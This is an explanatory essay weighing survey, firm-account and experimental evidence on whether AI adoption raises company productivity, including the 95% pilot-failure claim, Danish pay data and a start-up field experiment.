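Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, 2026) surveyed 734 American finance executives near the end of 2025. The executives estimated AI's effect on various results by choosing ranges such as "1 to 5%", and the researchers used the midpoint of each range. They defined large firms as those with at least 500 employees.

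| Change that executives attribute to AI | Small firms, 2025 | Small firms, 2026 (expected) | Large firms, 2025 | Large firms, 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed and accuracy of decisions | +2.1% | +3.3% | +1.6% | +3.1% |
| Output per worker | +1.7% | +3.0% | +2.1% | +3.1% |
| Revenue | +0.5% | +1.8% | +1.0% | +1.8% |
| Total employment | 0 | +0.1% | 0 | −0.7% |

Subtracting the change in employment from the change in revenue gives an implied gain in labour productivity, which averaged 0.6% in 2025. One firm in five reporting "1 to 5%" more revenue, and the rest reporting no change, would produce that average. The implied gain for 2026 is 1.8%, which is large for a single year compared with the 2.3% that the American executives in the other survey expected over three years.

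### Why revenue might lag behind

The executives' answers for 2025 are not quite consistent. If small firms had the same number of staff and each produced 1.7% more, the firms should have had 1.7% more to sell, but revenue rose by only 0.5%. Baslandze and colleagues think the rest of the gain will come later. Staff may spend the time they save experimenting and learning, and customers may get a better product before they pay more for it. In every sector, the gains in output per worker that executives reported for 2025 were close to the revenue-based gains they expected for 2026, which is consistent with a delay of about a year.

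But the same executives supplied both numbers, so the match shows only that they expect a delay. Executives who overrate AI would give the same answers. Comparing each firm's 2025 answers with its 2026 accounts would help to show whether the gains are delayed or overestimated.

Firms spend little to get these gains. The median small firm expected to spend $12,500 on AI in 2026 and the median large firm $300,000, or $357 and $258 per employee. Most of the money goes on subscriptions, services and training. Giving each worker more equipment and software accounted for roughly half of the productivity gain in the computer boom of the 1990s, but only about 15% in this survey, because the typical firm rents AI from companies that own the data centres.

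The executives also rated their reasons for investing in AI. Firms that rated new or better products as a very important reason had implied productivity gains about 0.8 percentage points higher in 2025 than other firms that invested in AI, and their forecasts for 2026 implied gains 1.2 points higher. The results were similar for firms that invested to reach or serve customers better. Firms that invested to improve decision-making or management showed no extra gain in either year, which is odd because executives ranked faster and more accurate decisions at or near the top of AI's benefits. Better decisions may take longer to earn money, or executives may be mistaking quick decisions for good ones.

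### The 95% failure rate and the $3.70 return

Two widely quoted figures also rely on what managers say, and they support opposite conclusions. The claim that 95% of corporate AI pilots fail comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a July 2025 report by Project NANDA, a group at MIT. The group interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 public AI projects. It reported that 60% of organisations had looked into custom or specialised generative AI tools, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put a tool into successful use. Success meant that users or executives had noticed a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit.

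The 95% is therefore a share of all organisations, including the 80% that never ran a pilot. One in four of those that ran a pilot succeeded, and some of the others may not have finished. General-purpose chatbots did better, with nearly 40% of organisations deploying them. The sample wasn't random, and the report relied on remarks by users and executives instead of financial accounts. The group behind the report also develops technology for AI agents, which the report recommends. The figures are some evidence that specialised tools often stall, but they don't establish a failure rate for corporate AI.

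One optimistic estimate is that companies earn $3.70 for every dollar they spend on generative AI. It comes from a 2024 survey of more than 4,000 business leaders by IDC, a market research firm. Microsoft, which sells generative AI, paid for the survey. Respondents estimated their own returns, and the survey didn't compare their companies with similar ones that hadn't bought AI.

Even if it were accurate, such a return would hardly affect a firm's productivity and could be too small to show in its accounts. A large firm that spends $258 per employee would get back about $955 per employee, which is less than 0.5% of revenue if revenue is $200,000 per employee.

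### What company accounts show

The researchers who found that firms investing in AI became flatter in the 2010s also studied those firms' growth. Over eight years, firms whose share of AI workers rose by one standard deviation more than at other firms had sales growth about 20 percentage points higher and employment growth about 18 points higher. They registered more trademarks and product patents, but showed no increase in productivity or in patents for better processes. AI seems to have helped these firms sell more, but they hired almost in proportion, so sales per worker barely changed.

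*Canaries in the Gold Mine* (Babina, He and Jiang, 2026) finds that AI investment was associated with faster productivity growth in recent years, though not in the previous decade. It again measures investment by the number of staff with AI skills, and includes generative AI and agents. Babina's *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact* reports that between 2018 and 2024 the gain was about one percentage point a year for each standard deviation of AI investment, and that it built up gradually.

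The researchers attribute the productivity gains to organisation capital, the lasting knowledge of how to run a particular firm that people build up by doing the work, such as a bakery chain's knowledge of which shops can share a delivery van. The gains came from AI jobs that add to this knowledge, such as redesigning a business process, and were largest in firms that had little of it to begin with. If that is right, AI raises productivity partly by changing management routines. But firms may hire AI specialists because they are already improving, and the link between AI hiring and productivity doesn't rule this out.

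Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, in *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026), matched a survey of more than 12,000 European firms to their accounts. Because better-run firms may be more likely to adopt AI, the study predicted each firm's adoption from the adoption rate of similar American firms, which the European firm's management doesn't affect. It estimated that adopting AI raised labour productivity by 4% without reducing employment. However, the kinds of firm that adopt AI quickly in America may be those whose markets are growing everywhere, in which case market growth would explain some of the 4%.

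Most firms buy AI rather than develop it, and the evidence that buyers become more productive is weaker. Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, reviewed 44 recent studies of firms and concluded that the effects on productivity are positive on average but limited. One of the studies compares French firms that develop AI with those that buy it. Both groups look more productive than other firms, but only the developers' advantage remains once the researchers account for selection. Buyers seem to have been more productive before they adopted AI.

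Economy-wide figures are no clearer. In a 2026 essay for the Economic Innovation Group, the economist Chad Syverson notes that US labour productivity has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, compared with about 1.5% in the 2010s. The faster growth began when spending on AI was still tiny, so AI can't have started it alone. Syverson also found that productivity growth had sped up more in industries that use more AI, but the link could be due to chance. Retail weakens the link most, because productivity there accelerated sharply with little use of AI. Without retail the link is more than twice as strong, but Syverson warns against dropping one industry that doesn't fit from so short a list.

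### Danish workers' pay and hours

Denmark has the most detailed records of what happened to workers after ChatGPT's release. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed people in 11 occupations that AI chatbots are especially likely to affect, including accountants, software developers and office clerks. The latest survey, in late 2024, covered 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. The researchers linked the answers to the tax authorities' monthly records of pay and hours, and compared users with similar non-users before and after chatbots arrived.

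In Denmark, two years after ChatGPT's release, using a chatbot had no measurable effect on earnings or recorded hours, and the estimates rule out average effects above 2%. Even people who used chatbots every day or said they had gained a lot saw no measurable effect. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use hired and dismissed staff at the same rate as others. Jobs for young people in occupations exposed to AI declined, as they did in the United States, but workplaces that had adopted chatbots weren't responsible for the decline.

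The study didn't test whether AI raises productivity, though it is often quoted as evidence that AI doesn't. Its Danish data on firms' revenue ended in 2022. In the 2025 version, chatbot users saved an average of 3% of their working time. If staff produced 3% more in the same hours for the same pay, the firm would be more productive, but earnings and hours would stay the same. In the later version, 85% of users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. Firms' accounts could show whether those tasks were worth anything to the firm.

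The surveys show some change in how firms organise work. Where employers neither encouraged chatbots nor provided tools or training, about 40% of workers had used one for their job and 7% did so daily. Where employers did all three, 93% had used one, 28% did so daily, and 19% said they saved more than an hour a day. Users with active employers were also about twice as likely to have taken on new tasks, such as checking AI's output or writing rules for its use (17% against 8%). Workers keen on AI may choose employers that encourage it, so the employers' efforts may not explain the whole gap.

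### Teaching start-ups where to use AI

All the studies so far compare firms that made their own choices about AI. Kim, Kim and Koning (2026) instead ran a field experiment for *Mapping AI into Production*, randomly dividing 515 start-ups on an online training programme into two groups in autumn 2025. Both groups got access to leading AI models, credits to use them and technical classes. One group also studied how other firms had reorganised their work around AI, while the other attended ordinary workshops on entrepreneurship.

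The cases were about how to organise work, not how to write instructions for a chatbot. According to a blogger, Buteau, who summarises the paper, one firm had automated all eight steps of collecting money from customers, and another built several prototypes at once instead of one at a time. The founders met for an hour a week over about ten weeks.

This design tests management because everyone had the tools. Suppose two bakery chains buy the same forecasting software and train their staff equally well, but only one learns that a rival moved its baking shift to the afternoon once it could trust the forecast. If that chain then does better, access to the software can't be the reason, because both chains have it. The experiment therefore measures the benefit of knowing where to use AI, but not the benefit of having AI compared with having none.

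The start-ups that studied the cases found 44% more uses for AI, mostly in product development and strategy. They completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to gain paying customers and had 1.9 times as much revenue. They also wanted 39.5% less outside investment, but no fewer staff. One start-up in the programme replaced its chain of dispatcher, bookkeeper, scheduler and debt collector with a series of AI modules, according to Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*

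The near-doubling of revenue is weaker evidence than the rise in AI uses and in paying customers. Only about a third of the firms had any revenue at the start, and the gains were largest among the top tenth. Suppose each group has ten firms, nine of which earn $1,000 each. If the tenth earns $10,000 in one group and $27,000 in the other, the second group has 1.9 times the revenue, although nine firms in ten did no better. The researchers' registered plan, *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (2025), also lists revenue as a secondary outcome. The primary outcomes were the number of AI uses, an index of progress and whether the firm still existed six months later.

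Ten weeks is a short time, and founders reported some of the results themselves. The results also cover only 515 of the 585 enrolled ventures mentioned in the plan. The final groups had 255 and 260 firms, so they lost similar numbers, but different kinds of firm could have left each group. The main limitation is that start-ups have few old routines, so their founders can reorganise much faster than a long-established manufacturer can. Still, access to an AI adviser made no clear difference on average in the Kenyan trial, whereas here all the firms had AI and gained from learning how others used it.

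### Why gains in tasks may not reach the accounts

Gains from AI are large in experiments and small in firms partly because the tasks studied make up only a small share of a firm's work. If a tool cuts the time for a task by 20%, and that task takes up a quarter of the day for a fifth of the staff, the firm saves 1% of its working hours. Similarly, a 15% increase in the problems customer service agents resolve per hour matters much more to a call centre than to a company that employs mostly engineers. Researchers also offer several other explanations, each of which leads to different predictions.

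The simplest explanation is shallow use. Most firms pay for a few subscriptions, and executives use AI for about an hour and a half a week. As Castellacci points out, surveys count a firm that drafts emails with AI as the same kind of user as a firm that rebuilt its production around it, which hides the effect on the second firm. If this is the main reason, firms randomly pushed into wider use should gain more, and the start-ups in the experiment did. But Baslandze and colleagues found that spending more on AI made little difference among firms that invested in it. Spending may be a poor measure of how deeply a firm uses AI, since the two groups of start-ups had equally generous budgets.

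Firms may also need time to reorganise, because speeding up one step doesn't speed up the whole process if the next step is slow. If the bakery chain's AI designs a new cake in an hour but head office approves recipes once a month, the chain launches no more cakes than before. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, expects such bottlenecks to delay gains in economic statistics. If firms do need this time, the same firms should become more productive each year after adopting AI, especially those that change their routines. The gradual gains between 2018 and 2024 fit this explanation. So does the growth of American factories after their early loss, though they hadn't clearly made up for that loss by 2021.

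AI may produce gains that the firm doesn't keep. Customers may get lower prices or better service, staff may have easier work, and competition may cancel the rest. For example, if every bakery in a city improves its website with AI, none of them wins customers from the others. Evidence of this would be falling prices or rising quality where AI use is high, while revenue per worker stays flat. The Danish data rule out pay gains above 2%, but they don't rule out easier work.

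Accounts can also miss gains that firms have already made. Suppose the bakery chain has 100 workers and output of 100, and moves five of them to redesigning its ordering system for a year. Output falls to 95, and the accounts show a loss of 5%, although the five produced something valuable. The next year all 100 are back at their old work and the new system lifts output to 104. Measured productivity rises by more than 9%, but the real improvement is 4%. This is how Syverson explains the J-curve. For earlier technologies, productivity could be understated for more than a decade. If measurement were the only problem, counting such projects as investment would make the dip disappear. But it wasn't the only problem in the American factories, which also held more half-finished goods and appear to have cut staff.

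Finally, the true effect may be small. *Artificial intelligence adoption and productivity in Canadian firms* (Li and Liu, 2026) cites an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will add 0.5–0.7% to total factor productivity over a decade, and one by the bank Goldman Sachs that it will add up to 1.5 percentage points to labour productivity growth every year. Acemoglu's view would gain support if firms that use AI heavily, and have reorganised around it, still showed no gain after several years, but nobody has yet followed such firms for that long with generative AI. The 4% gain in Europe and the recent gains in America already look large beside Acemoglu's estimate, but they apply to firms that adopted AI or invested heavily in it, while his estimate covers the whole economy.
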